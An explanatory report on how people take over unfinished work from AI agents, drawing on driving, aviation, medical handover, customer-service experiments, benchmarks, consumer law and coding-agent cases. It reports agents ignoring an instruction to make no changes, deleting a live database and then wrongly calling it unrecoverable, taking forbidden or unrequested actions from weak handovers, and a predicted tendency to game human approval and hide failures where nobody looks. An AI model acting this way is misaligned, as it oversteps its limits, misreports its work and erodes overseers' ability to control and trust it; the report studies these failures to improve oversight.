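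Researchers have studied how drivers take over from automation far more than how clerks do. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average or median takeover times from 129 studies, almost all of which used simulators. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they had practised a takeover, and when the alert used sound or vibration. They responded more slowly if they had been holding a device or looking away from the road. Age had no consistent effect. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, a separate review of 51 studies, found that alerts were associated with 64.7% shorter takeover times.

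Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, report an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds across 520 cases, with averages in individual cases ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A designer who allows only the average time will fail many people, and even a limit somewhat above the average can fail the few who take much longer than the rest. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, note that collisions come from these outliers.

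These times are also a poor measure of understanding. Timing usually stops when the driver first steers or brakes, which she may do before she understands what is ahead. A clerk could likewise press "cancel" in three seconds without knowing why. She also can't take in 400 refunds at a glance, the way a driver can take in the road.

People take longer when they have more time. In an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers with three seconds available took 1.14 seconds on average, and those with seven took 3.04. The average of almost 20 seconds came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. Liang and colleagues conclude that extra time helps up to a point, but that drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. They suggest predicting how long a particular driver will need and adding a buffer, but don't establish how large it should be.

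Other cases can also use up the time. Suppose a clerk needs three minutes per case and usually receives ten an hour, half of what she can handle. Then the courier's tracking system fails and 60 cases arrive at once. The average wait is about an hour and a half, and the last case waits nearly three hours. Agents that share a model or a data source are likely to get stuck at the same time, so a firm that staffs for the average hour will be short of people when it needs them most. The fallback state therefore has to be safe for hours. The shop can also put the most urgent cases first and group those with the same cause, so the clerk makes one decision about the tracking failure instead of 60.

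### Not knowing who is in control

Airline pilots have long had trouble keeping track of what their automation is doing. *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (Nadine Sarter and David Woods, 1995) describes how pilots misjudge which mode is active and then take an action that would be right in a different one. The automation can also change modes without a new command, for example when the aircraft reaches a set altitude, so a pilot who remembers the last instruction she gave may still be wrong about the current mode.

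In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg. Investigators thought the crew had probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but that the system was in a mode that treated the entry as 3,300 feet per minute, a far steeper descent.

AI agents have modes too. A developer who thinks her coding agent is in a planning mode might write "delete the old database" to see what it proposes. If the agent is actually in a mode that bypasses permissions, it may delete the database.

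Confusion about the mode easily leads to confusion about who is responsible. The clerk may take "400 refunds need attention" to mean that the agent is dealing with them, while the agent has marked the case "escalated" and stopped working on it. The clerk and the agent can also both refund the same customer. A change of status has to reach everyone who might act on the old one. In 2025, police detained a US school student over an AI gun alert that reviewers had already cancelled.

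Pilots guard against this with a spoken exchange in which one says "you have control" and the other replies "I have control". In software, the equivalent is a single record that names who holds the case and changes only when the receiver accepts the case. The payment system can then refuse instructions from anyone else. If nobody accepts within a few minutes, the case should go to another person, while the work stays in its fallback state.

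Permissions cause a related problem when they outlast the mode that justified them. Suppose the clerk works through the disputed refunds with the agent and raises its limit from £100 to £1,000 because she is checking every payment. If the limit stays in place after she goes home, the agent can still issue refunds of up to £1,000 without her checking them.

People can also give an agent access without noticing. *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*, by Shivam, reports that OpenAI's browser agent Operator could hand control back to the user when it got stuck. If a user takes over such a browser, signs in to her bank and then returns control, the agent may be able to move her money. Permissions should therefore expire when control changes hands, and the system that carries out actions should recheck permissions each time it does so.

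### What the summary leaves out, and what it should leave out

Doctors hand over their patients at every change of shift, so hospitals have tested ways to pass on unfinished work. Amy Starmer and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, studied a structured handover called I-PASS in the children's units of nine hospitals. The departing doctor states how ill the patient is, summarises the case, lists what needs doing, and explains what might go wrong and what to do about it. The arriving doctor then repeats the main points.

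Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3, without a significant increase in the time spent on handovers. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed, and the programme included training as well as the new format. Designers of agents could still copy parts of the format. The lists from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* and *Agentic Metacognition* don't include what might go wrong next, or a step where the receiver repeats the information back.

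A summary can also mention the right fact and still mislead. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, gave AI agents simulated office tasks that they had to stop until somebody resolved a problem, such as a missing security approval for a document. One agent correctly identified the problem, another step produced a handover, and a second agent acted on it. The second agent never took the forbidden action when the handover stated the condition in full, but took it 60.8% of the time when the handover presented the condition as somebody else's to settle. Such a handover might still mention the missing approval, but as a formality.

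Sun and colleagues then replayed 64 handovers, most of them damaged in this way, through two versions of the last step. The agents took the forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. This fell to zero when the handover also stated that the work must stop, what was missing, who could supply it, and what to do meanwhile. In a related test, an instruction to stop was enough by itself, but when the missing condition was named without that instruction, agents still took a forbidden action in 73.4% of runs. A handover should therefore include the instruction to stop ("do not send") as well as the missing condition ("approval missing").

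The experiment may overstate how common this failure is in practice, because the researchers had told the last agent to treat mere caveats as non-binding. No people took part, and a clerk might stop to ask about the approval. The results also suggest that having the last agent check its authorisation is a safeguard that doesn't depend on a good summary. When Sun and colleagues prompted the agent to do this, forbidden actions fell to 1.6%, even though the handovers were as damaged as before.

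Making the summary longer also has a drawback, because the person who takes over may see private information she doesn't need. In September 2026, the Reuters report *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, published by The Business Times, described a test at Meta, the owner of Facebook. Muse could telephone US businesses to book a haircut or ask for a quote, but some hung up when they heard an AI. For half of its employees, Meta therefore let the agent pass such requests to human contractors, who placed the calls.

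Some tests indicated that human callers could raise the success rate to between 95% and 98%. Reuters reports that the rate for the AI alone was lower but gives no exact figure. Employees warned that a bug could expose information to the callers that they did not need, and one reported that a contractor had made a racist reference during a call about his internet bill. A Meta vice-president admitted that the company should not have started without proper disclosures, and said it had rolled the feature back for now.

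Reuters describes warnings about privacy, not a known leak. Meta had promoted Muse partly on its protections, including an isolated computer for each user and separate storage for passwords, but these can't control what a contractor does with information the agent passes on. A caller checking whether a shop has a kettle in stock needs to know only which kettle and which shop, while one negotiating a bill may need the customer's name, account number and security answers. The agent could send only what each call requires and ask the user before revealing more, rather than forward the whole conversation, which *Agentic Metacognition* recommends.

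Automated services were already using human helpers in 2019. Shivam reports that about a quarter of calls that year by Google's Duplex, an AI system that made restaurant bookings, began with a human caller, and 15% of the rest needed one to step in, so a person was involved in about 36% of calls. Users can't judge what to share with a service like this unless the company tells them that a person may take over.

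### Experiments with language-model agents

So far, few experiments have studied people taking over from language-model agents. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the most informative one, a field experiment on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao. The experiment ran in August 2024, so the agent was much weaker than current ones. Customer service workers supervised the agent's chats and could take one over at any time. An algorithm also prompted them to take over if the agent couldn't solve the problem or the customer seemed frustrated.

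The researchers compared 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar ones that other workers had handled from the start. Customers rated the service from one to five, and a repeat contact means the customer came back about the same issue within seven days.

| What triggered the takeover | Share of the agent's chats | Change in rating | Change in repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm: problem beyond the agent | 44.1% | −0.01 (not significant) | +0.4 points (not significant) |
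| Algorithm: frustrated customer | 8.6% | −0.93 | +6.0 points |
| The worker's own judgement | 12.3% | −0.52 | −3.2 points (not significant at 5%) |
| No takeover | 35.0% | −0.86 | −0.6 points (not significant) |

Workers rescued chats well when the agent had met a problem it couldn't solve, but poorly when the customer was already frustrated. With frustrated customers, they showed less initiative and sent about nine messages after taking over, compared with about ten in the other chats. Wang and colleagues think workers put in less effort because these chats seemed beyond saving. These takeovers also came later in the conversation, so the researchers recommend stepping in earlier.

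That advice is sensible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Wang and colleagues randomised which workers had the agent, but not when those workers took over chats from it. They also compared chats in which the customer had become frustrated with similar chats in which many customers probably stayed calm. Some of the frustrated customers would have given a low rating whoever served them. Alibaba could test the effect of timing by making the frustration alarm more sensitive for a random half of chats.

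Other recent work leaves people out. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) and *Handoff Debt* (2026) study what happens when one model continues another's programming task. *The Handoff Tax* compares a summary written by the departing model with one written by the model taking over. The same comparison would be useful with people. *HAS-Bench* (2026) tests forms of human participation, but GPT-4.1 plays the human by default. A simulated user can show whether a handover contains enough information, but not whether a tired clerk will read it. None of these experiments measured how long a person needs to understand an agent's unfinished work, which was the longest step in the refund example.

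### How people lose the ability to take over

The clerk's 120 seconds may also grow over the years. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people are bad at watching for something that rarely happens. Taking over also requires practised skill and current knowledge of the plant, both of which operators get from doing the work the machine now does.

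The operator needs more skill than before, since she takes over only when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant may cope because they once ran it by hand, but that their successors won't have that experience. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training.

The same thing could happen at the coat shop without anyone making an obviously bad decision. Five clerks settle 200 disputes a day. The agent does well for a month, so the manager raises its limit, then raises it again after another good month. Eventually the agent refers only 2% of cases, so the clerks see four unusual disputes a day between them, and a clerk who joins the following year never learns what an ordinary dispute looks like.

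The National Academies describe a related finding, the "lumberjack effect": more automation improves results while everything works but can make failures harder to recover from. Suppose an agent fails in 5% of cases and a well-practised clerk rescues 90% of those, so 0.5% of all cases end badly. A better agent fails in only 2%, but the clerk is out of practice and rescues 60%, so 0.8% end badly. If the agent fails in only 1% and she still rescues 60%, 0.4% end badly, which is lower than the original 0.5%. More automation can therefore make a system safer despite the loss of skill, but only if failures become rarer faster than people get worse at handling them.

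Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite research on lost skills, weaker critical thinking and reduced vigilance among people who use automation. In a 2025 study of colonoscopy, for instance, doctors who had begun using AI routinely found fewer growths without it than they had before. Some of the other evidence is weaker, including developers' own accounts and an early study of brain activity during essay writing. Much of the evidence concerns people who use AI to do their work, which isn't quite the same as overseeing an agent. The phrase therefore overstates the evidence, though an overseer who no longer does the work loses practice in the same way.

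Their version adds a feedback loop that Bainbridge's machines did not have. If developers train an agent on careless approvals, it may learn to write summaries that win easy approval, which gives the next overseer less reason to look closely. Approval fatigue can start this loop without anyone intending it. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that an agent could confine its failures to work it predicts people won't inspect. They have predicted the loop but not measured it, and it would be weaker if developers trained agents on verified outcomes instead of approvals.

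People might adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts, and the user has to follow its plan while it runs. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. These are reasons to expect slower adaptation, but they don't show that people can't adapt. A firm could check whether its staff are adapting by testing every few months how well they handle cases without the agent.

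Better explanations and logs can solve only part of the problem. Mitchell and colleagues do propose several tools as remedies, but a person needs skill and attention to use an explanation, and an explanation can be wrong or make her trust the agent too much. A better interface also can't give her a break or make up for lost practice.

Mitchell and colleagues disagree with people who expect oversight to become unnecessary once developers have trained agents to do reliably what people want. They say that nobody has shown this yet and that existing rules still require oversight. They add that training on people's preferences can't replace oversight if those people favour answers that discourage checking. This is a good argument for today's agents, but the case for keeping a person ready to take over would be much weaker for a narrow task in which an agent had a long record of verified success.

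Regular practice is the most direct remedy. The National Academies cite studies in which periods of manual work helped people keep their skills and stay engaged. The shop could have its clerks settle a random 5% of disputes, ten a day, without seeing the agent's answer. This would take some time, but the same cases could also serve as the random check on the agent's accuracy described earlier. Ordinary disputes won't prepare the clerks for a failed batch, so they should also rehearse a timed takeover occasionally.

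### Who takes the blame

If the clerk fails to stop the 400 refunds, the log will show that the agent referred the batch to her and that she didn't cancel it. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure, despite having had little control over what happened, and this protects the automated system and the company behind it.

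One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. They made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that blaming the pilots alone overlooks how automation had shaped both their skills and the situation they faced.

The last person to receive a case is sometimes at fault. A clerk who had ten minutes and a clear summary but never opened the case bears some responsibility for the loss. If she had only 90 seconds for a task that takes 180, she isn't responsible, and the shop should look instead at whoever decided that the agent could wait so long before alerting her. To tell these situations apart, the shop needs to record when the alert reached the clerk, what her screen showed and which actions she could take.

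## Customer service and the transfer to human staff

In five minutes, a clerk at the coat shop may explain the returns policy, look up an order, change a delivery address and waive a fee. An agent could safely do some of these tasks but not others, and the shop has to decide which ones before it can decide when to transfer a customer to a person.

### Four kinds of service action

TechTarget's *Autonomous service still needs a human handoff* describes how Furnished Finder, a rental listings company, is extending its AI assistant in stages. The assistant starts with basic questions. The company is now considering letting it read customers' accounts, and then change them, for example by updating a listing's calendar. A fourth kind of action is making an exception, which gives a customer something the company's rules don't provide for.

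| Action | Can the shop undo a mistake? | What can verify the action | Suitable mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question | Only if it learns who relied on the answer | The written policy | The agent alone, with a sample checked later |
| Look into an account | Not once a stranger has seen the details | A login or a code sent to the customer | The agent alone, after an automatic identity check |
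| Change something | Often, until the goods or the money leave | The order record and a spending limit | The agent alone for small, reversible changes; otherwise a person approves |
| Make an exception | Usually, but taking back a promise angers the customer | Often nothing, because the rules don't cover the case | A person decides, using facts the agent has gathered |

A clerk adds little to an account lookup, since a login identifies the customer better than she can, but she adds much more when a customer needs an exception. The review rule requires an estimate of the agent's error rate. If a customer returns a coat three weeks late because of a death in the family, the shop has no record of past right answers from which to make that estimate, so somebody with authority has to decide what is fair.

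Some account changes are also harder to verify than others. A billing dispute is harder than a cancellation because someone has to work out what happened instead of following a rule. Chatbots resolved 58% of returns or cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes, according to Gartner figures cited by New York City's consumer agency. Under30CEO's *AI Customer Service Rules* reports both numbers and notes that the research is old.

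A customer's emotional state can justify an exception to the table. Someone who is frightened or grieving may need a person even for a simple question, and the Taobao experiment suggests transferring customers before they get angry.

### Who answers for a wrong answer

Answering questions carries risk, even though it seems the safest of the four because the agent changes nothing. The customer may act on what the agent tells her, as happened in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024.

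When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a traveller could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. But Air Canada refused the refund because it didn't allow claims after travel, as another page of its website explained. According to the tribunal, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and found that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

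The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot in the 2022 conversation was much cruder than today's agents. But the reasoning doesn't depend on the technology. A shop should treat what its agent says about money as a promise it may have to keep, and have the agent quote the policy instead of paraphrasing it. One wrong answer costs the shop little, but an agent may repeat it to every customer who asks.

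### Agents that take the routine cases

In the first of two common designs, an agent talks to the customer and staff take the cases it can't finish. In the Taobao experiment by Wang and colleagues, only 5.8% of chats were standard enough for the agent. Of the chats it handled, it finished 35% without staff taking over, which suggests it could have closed about 2% of all chats alone.

Those chats were 64.6% shorter than similar ones that people handled. Chats that a worker had to take over because the problem was beyond the agent were 19.1% longer than if a person had handled them from the start, and those taken over when the customer was already frustrated were 40.8% longer. Overall, the standard chats became 16.8% shorter, but their average rating fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale.

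The same workers also handled the non-standard chats, without the agent. Ratings for these chats rose by 0.09 points, apparently because workers had more attention to spare and switched between conversations less often. Satisfaction fell by more than this among customers who got the agent, but the average rating across all chats did not change significantly because 94% of chats were non-standard.

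Alibaba could instead have assigned the supervision to specialists. Wang and colleagues think specialists might notice frustration sooner, but would lose touch with ordinary cases and spend their days with angry customers. The gain on the other chats might also disappear. Pay could matter too, because the paper describes a quality bonus for non-standard chats but only payment by volume for standard ones. A worker may therefore have earned nothing extra for winning back a frustrated customer.

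### An assistant that advises the representative

In the second design, a human representative talks to the customer throughout, and an AI assistant suggests what to say. The representative never has to take over an unfamiliar conversation, but she may still accept a bad suggestion without thinking.

The best-known study of this design, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, covered 5,179 support staff, according to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023). The company introduced the assistant in phases, so the researchers could compare staff who had it with staff who were still waiting. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that access raised the number of issues resolved per hour by about 14%, and *Talk Less, Verify More* (2026) gives 15% for the version of the study published in 2025. Newer and less skilled staff gained the most,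 while the most skilled gained little. One explanation is that the assistant passed on the habits of the best staff to everyone else.

A later experiment found smaller gains. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,940 Taobao representatives with less than a year's experience. A random 2,895 of them got an AI assistant for four weeks in early 2024. At the start of each chat, it drafted a diagnosis of the problem and a proposed solution, which the representative could send with one click, edit or ignore.

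Access to the assistant shortened the average chat by only 1.1%, or about six seconds, and raised ratings by 0.04 points. It did not significantly change how often customers came back with the same issue within three days, which happened after 38% of chats. The effect on speed is small partly because representatives used the drafts in only about a fifth of chats. If all the time saved came from those chats, they became roughly 5% shorter. The earlier study also covered longer technical conversations with business customers, where an assistant can help more.

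The representatives with the best previous ratings got worse, with lower ratings and more customers coming back. Ni and colleagues found that these representatives spent more time away in other chats and replied more slowly later on when they used the assistant, and suggest that it disrupted a working routine. Over-reliance is a less likely cause, because the top group used the drafts less than others did. A firm could make the assistant optional for staff who do well without it and check whether their customers return less often.

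Customers also wrote shorter messages and sent fewer pictures. That saves them effort if the diagnosis is right. But in the coat shop's first dispute, the clerk found the real mistake in the customer's photograph, and a confident early diagnosis might have kept anyone from asking for it.

### When the customer also has to act

Some problems require action from both the agent and the customer. A phone company's agent can switch on roaming for an account, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode on her phone. The agent has to explain what to do, find out whether it worked and decide what to try next, without seeing her screen.

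*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong et al., 2025) tests this "dual-control" problem with 114 phone-support tasks in which another language model plays the customer and operates a simulated phone. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks, compared with 74% in a shop setting where the customer only supplies information. In a second version of the phone tasks, the agent received a written summary of the problem and controlled the phone itself. GPT-4.1 did 18 percentage points better in this version, and o4-mini did 25 points better. Guiding the customer was therefore a large part of the difficulty, but not all of it, since both models did worse as tasks needed more steps even when they had full control.

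The customer's skill also affected the agents' performance. The agents usually did better with a simulated office administrator who follows instructions calmly than with a simulated retired librarian who finds technology overwhelming and offers information only when asked.

Newer models have almost eliminated failures on this test. Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* lists a top score of 99.1%, so an agent with full control could score at most 0.9 points higher than the leading model working with a customer. However, the tasks are public, and developers may have trained their models on similar ones.

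A simulated customer is also easier to deal with than a real one. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on tasks from an earlier version of the benchmark. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less when something went wrong. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that changing the model that plays the customer could shift an agent's success rate by up to 9 points. Among real participants, agents consistently served speakers of African American Vernacular English worse than speakers of Standard American English. Because a good average can hide such a gap, a firm should compare results across groups of customers before it lets an agent work alone.

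Agents still do much worse when the rules are long. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on bank support with about 700 documents on products and procedures. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reports in its own *τ-knowledge* that the best model passed 25.5% of tasks at launch in March 2026. The best score is now 51.3%, according to Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*. Some models did what the customer wanted but also took actions she hadn't requested, such as filing a fraud dispute when she had asked only for a replacement card. Limiting approval to the requested action would prevent this.

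Sierra also reports that GPT-5.5 passed 37.4% of the tasks on a single attempt and 20.6% on all four attempts. If it had been equally likely to pass every task, it would have passed only about 2% on all four. It must therefore handle some kinds of cases reliably and fail at others almost every time. A bank can use repeated tests to find the kinds it handles reliably and send the rest to staff.

Agents do worse in speech than in text. ZenML (2026) reports that in Sierra's tests of spoken service, which included noise and accents, the success rate rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, or 79% of the rate for text agents.

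### Klarna's reversal

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. It said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time staff, matched them on customer satisfaction, cut repeat inquiries by 25% and solved problems in under two minutes instead of eleven.

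In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a human. He said that Klarna had put too much weight on cost and that this had lowered quality. Klarna still kept its AI assistant, and later that year it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 people.

Klarna could count the conversations directly, but its other claims need a comparison. If the assistant kept the easy questions and passed the hard ones on, it would look much faster than the staff even if it were no better at anything. Klarna didn't publish a randomised test. In Taobao's randomised test, chats that the agent finished alone were also much shorter, but customers rated them lower and came back about as often. Siemiatkowski's admission shows that Klarna's management came to think quality had fallen, but not by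 how much, or whether the assistant caused it.

### What a closed case can hide

Companies often judge a service agent by the share of cases it closes without help from staff. Suppose the coat shop's agent takes 1,000 chats in a month and closes 800. Of those customers, 280 write again within a week about the same problem, and another 120 give up or dispute the charge with their card company. The shop reports a rate of 80%, although the agent has solved at most 400 cases, or 40%.

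The shop then moves the "talk to a person" button to the bottom of a third menu, and the agent closes 900 chats. If a chat with a clerk costs £5, this saves £500, although the agent has solved no more problems than before. The saving appears in the service budget at once, but the lost customers only show up later in the sales figures, and perhaps nobody will connect the two.

Pricing can strengthen this incentive. A supplier that is paid only when no person steps in has a reason to make transfers to staff difficult. Charging the same fee either way avoids this, but it gives the supplier less reason to make its agent solve problems. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* reports that Zendesk, which sells service software, began billing separately in May 2026 for conversations that an AI starts and a person finishes.

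Repeat contacts reveal some of the unsolved cases, provided the shop counts telephone calls and emails as well as chats. The shop also needs a baseline, since 43% of all Taobao chats led to another contact within seven days, and people handled nearly all of those chats. Repeat contacts also miss customers who give up. Customers gave low ratings to chats that the agent finished alone. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the agent's style of communication, because repeat contacts didn't rise, but some of those customers may have stopped trying. Ratings are incomplete too, since customers rated only 17% of the chats.

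The shop can check its own records for further evidence, such as whether the refund reached the customer's bank and whether she later disputed the charge. It should also track how many people asked for a clerk, how long they waited and how many left before reaching one. To measure the agent's effect, the shop could send a random 5% of eligible customers straight to staff and compare the two groups' outcomes a month later.

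### Rights to reach a person

A firm that profits from making staff hard to reach may not fix this voluntarily, and several governments have intervened. EU law contains several narrow rights to human customer service but no general one.

The General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask for a human to intervene in certain fully automated company decisions that have a legal or similarly serious effect on them. Closing an account might qualify, but a £20 fee probably wouldn't. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give users a way to contact them that doesn't rely solely on automated tools. Since June 2026, EU rules on financial services sold at a distance have let consumers ask for a person when the seller uses a tool such as a chatbot. Spain went further with a December 2025 law that lets customers of large companies ask for a person and gives those companies a year to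 adapt.

California's law AB 1609, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual US revenue, according to Fox Rothschild's *California AB 1609 Requires Large Businesses To Disclose AI Customer Service Bots* (2026). During business hours, they must offer a simple way to ask for a person on every service channel. They must make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to give her an appointment within one business day. Hospitals are exempt when they provide patient care.

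Only public prosecutors can directly enforce California's law on access to human customer service, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. National Law Review's *California’s New Chatbot Law Requires Human Customer-Service Access* notes that customers may still be able to sue under the state's unfair competition law. Maine and Utah require only that companies disclose their chatbots.

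New York City proposed a rule in October 2026 that would make it a deceptive practice for a business to offer help and then repeatedly fail to address the customer's question. The rule would also stop businesses from blaming the technology for unlawful conduct, which is close to what Air Canada tried. At the federal level, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has warned that poor chatbots can mishandle disputes and make staff hard to reach, according to EURweb's *Is That Customer Service Agent AI?* The warning does not give customers a right to speak to a person. A Senate bill introduced in 2025, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, would let callers ask for a transfer to someone in the United States.

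The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1609 partly because a fixed deadline could push staff to rush calls to reach the next person in the queue. That risk is real, since the deadline covers how soon a customer reaches someone, not whether that person helps. A company could meet the deadline by connecting a customer who wants a refund to a clerk who sees only the AI agent's summary and cannot change its decision, which would leave her no more likely to get the refund.

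## Software development and the limits of code review

Software suits autonomous coordination mainly because a programmer can often find out within minutes whether a change works. An automated test runs part of a program and compares the result with the expected one, so an agent can find and fix many of its own mistakes without asking anybody. Some decisions cannot be tested this way, such as whether a clerk should make an exception for a grieving customer.

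Mistakes in code are also fairly easy to contain and reverse. Most developers use Git, a system that records every change and can restore earlier versions. An agent can work in a separate copy of the code, and its changes affect nobody else until someone merges that copy into the main version. The work is often easy to divide too, because agents can change different files of a large program at the same time.

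These advantages are much smaller when nobody has decided what the program should do, or when a change affects something Git can't restore, such as a customer's order.

### One change from request to release

Suppose the coat shop's customers want to swap a coat for another size without first getting a refund. The manager asks for an "exchange" button on the returns page.

| Stage | What happens | Mode |
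|---|---|---|
| Request | The manager and the developer decide who pays if the new size costs more | Close human integration |
| Design | The developer decides which system reserves the new coat, using options an agent has drafted | Close human integration |
| Code | Agents write the button, the stock check and the emails in separate copies | Autonomous coordination |
| Tests | Agents run the tests and fix what fails | Autonomous coordination, after a person has decided what the tests must prove |
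| Review | An agent reads every change, and the developer reads the parts that handle payments and customer data | Both |
| Live database | An agent rehearses the change on a copy, and the developer starts it on the real orders | Close human integration |
| Release | The developer offers the button to 5% of customers, and software withdraws it if errors rise | A person starts it, then autonomous coordination |

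Tests only check a program against what somebody thought to write down. If nobody has decided who pays the difference in price when a customer exchanges a coat, an agent may pick an answer, write code for it, and write a test that the code passes. Tests can miss security flaws for a similar reason. It is easy to test that a customer can exchange her own coat, but a developer has to think of the attack before she can test whether a stranger could exchange it. A poor design may also pass every test and cause trouble only a year later, when the shop opens a second warehouse.

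*Agentsway* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar division, in which a person approves the plan and agents write and test the code in isolated environments. The evaluation covers the quality of plans and prompts in one project, so it can't show whether this division produces better software.

Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Assistance to Autonomy*, reviewed 92 studies of agents in software development. The most studied stages were maintenance (20 studies), testing (18), deployment and operations (14), and coding (12). Only seven studies covered requirements and three covered design. They concluded that agents have advanced furthest where a machine can check the output, and that the earlier stages need better ways to check results more than they need better models.

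This ranking is based on publications, so it is a poor guide to how much companies use agents. Only 13 of the 92 studies took place in a company, and none of those was mainly about coding, although agents now write most of the code at some firms. Many of the systems in the highly ranked deployment category monitor logs and measurements, so the ranking doesn't show that companies let agents release software freely. In one deployment system that helps decide whether car software is ready for release, a planning agent sets the strategy and a second agent can choose only from a fixed list of actions.

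### Permission to change live systems

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, even though he had told it to make no more changes without his permission. It then told him that the data could not be recovered, but he was able to restore it.

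*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) mentions Replit's database erasures as an example of irreversible errors by coding agents. In Lemkin's case the error was reversible, but only because a way to restore the data existed and he tried it despite what the agent had said.

Lemkin's instruction did not remove the agent's technical ability to delete the database. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones. The coat shop could give its agent one password with full rights over a test copy and another that can only read selected live data. Any attempt by the agent to delete real orders would then fail. The developer would start any change to the live database herself, after checking that she can restore the backup.

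Separate passwords aren't enough if merged code goes live automatically. An agent that can merge its own work could include a command that deletes the orders, and the release system, which has permission to delete them, would run it. The shop also has to hold back any code that alters the live database until the developer approves it. These changes are much rarer than ordinary edits, so she has time to read them carefully.

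### Porting Bun to Rust

The largest well-documented project of this kind is the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and uses it in Claude Code. Bun's creator, Sumner, wanted to switch because Rust rejects many memory errors before the program runs (*Rewriting Bun in Rust*, 2026). Agents using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 converted 535,496 lines in 11 days, using about 50 workflows that looped through writing, reviewing and correcting code. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

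Sumner, the supervising engineer, spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, then read over the resulting guide. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For most of the 11 days he read the agents' output and looked for problems. When he found one, he usually had Claude change the workflow that had produced it, so the mistake wouldn't recur in hundreds of other files. He also decided when the result was good enough to merge.

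The first attempt to run the agents together failed within about two minutes. The agents shared one working copy, and some used Git commands that set aside or discarded unfinished changes, including one another's. Sumner banned those commands. A separate copy for each agent would have filled the disk, so Sumner eventually used four working copies, each shared by 16 agents.

None of the new code worked at first. Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how the agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, mostly while the team slept, and then spent several days getting the tests to pass. At Anthropic's public prices, the port would have cost $165,000.

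The project had two unusual advantages. The old program already defined what the new one should do, so most of the work of agreeing on requirements was unnecessary. Bun also had a test suite with a million checks, written in a language that didn't depend on Zig or Rust. Gergely thinks a similar project needs a very strong test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code. A company with few tests, or one that wants a new product, should expect much less from the same method.

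Sumner works for the company that sells the model, but others could see that Bun's new version went into use. By 19 July 2026, Willison (2026) had found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Claude Code, which suggested that the port was already running on many people's computers. This is good evidence that the port worked well enough to ship, but it doesn't show how many new bugs the port introduced or how easily people will maintain code that they mostly didn't read.

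### Planners and workers

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, described a different coordination problem in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026). Cursor first gave all its agents equal status and let them claim tasks in a shared file, with a lock to stop two agents from taking the same task. Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and 20 agents got only as much done as two or three. The agents also avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, since none of them was responsible for the whole problem.

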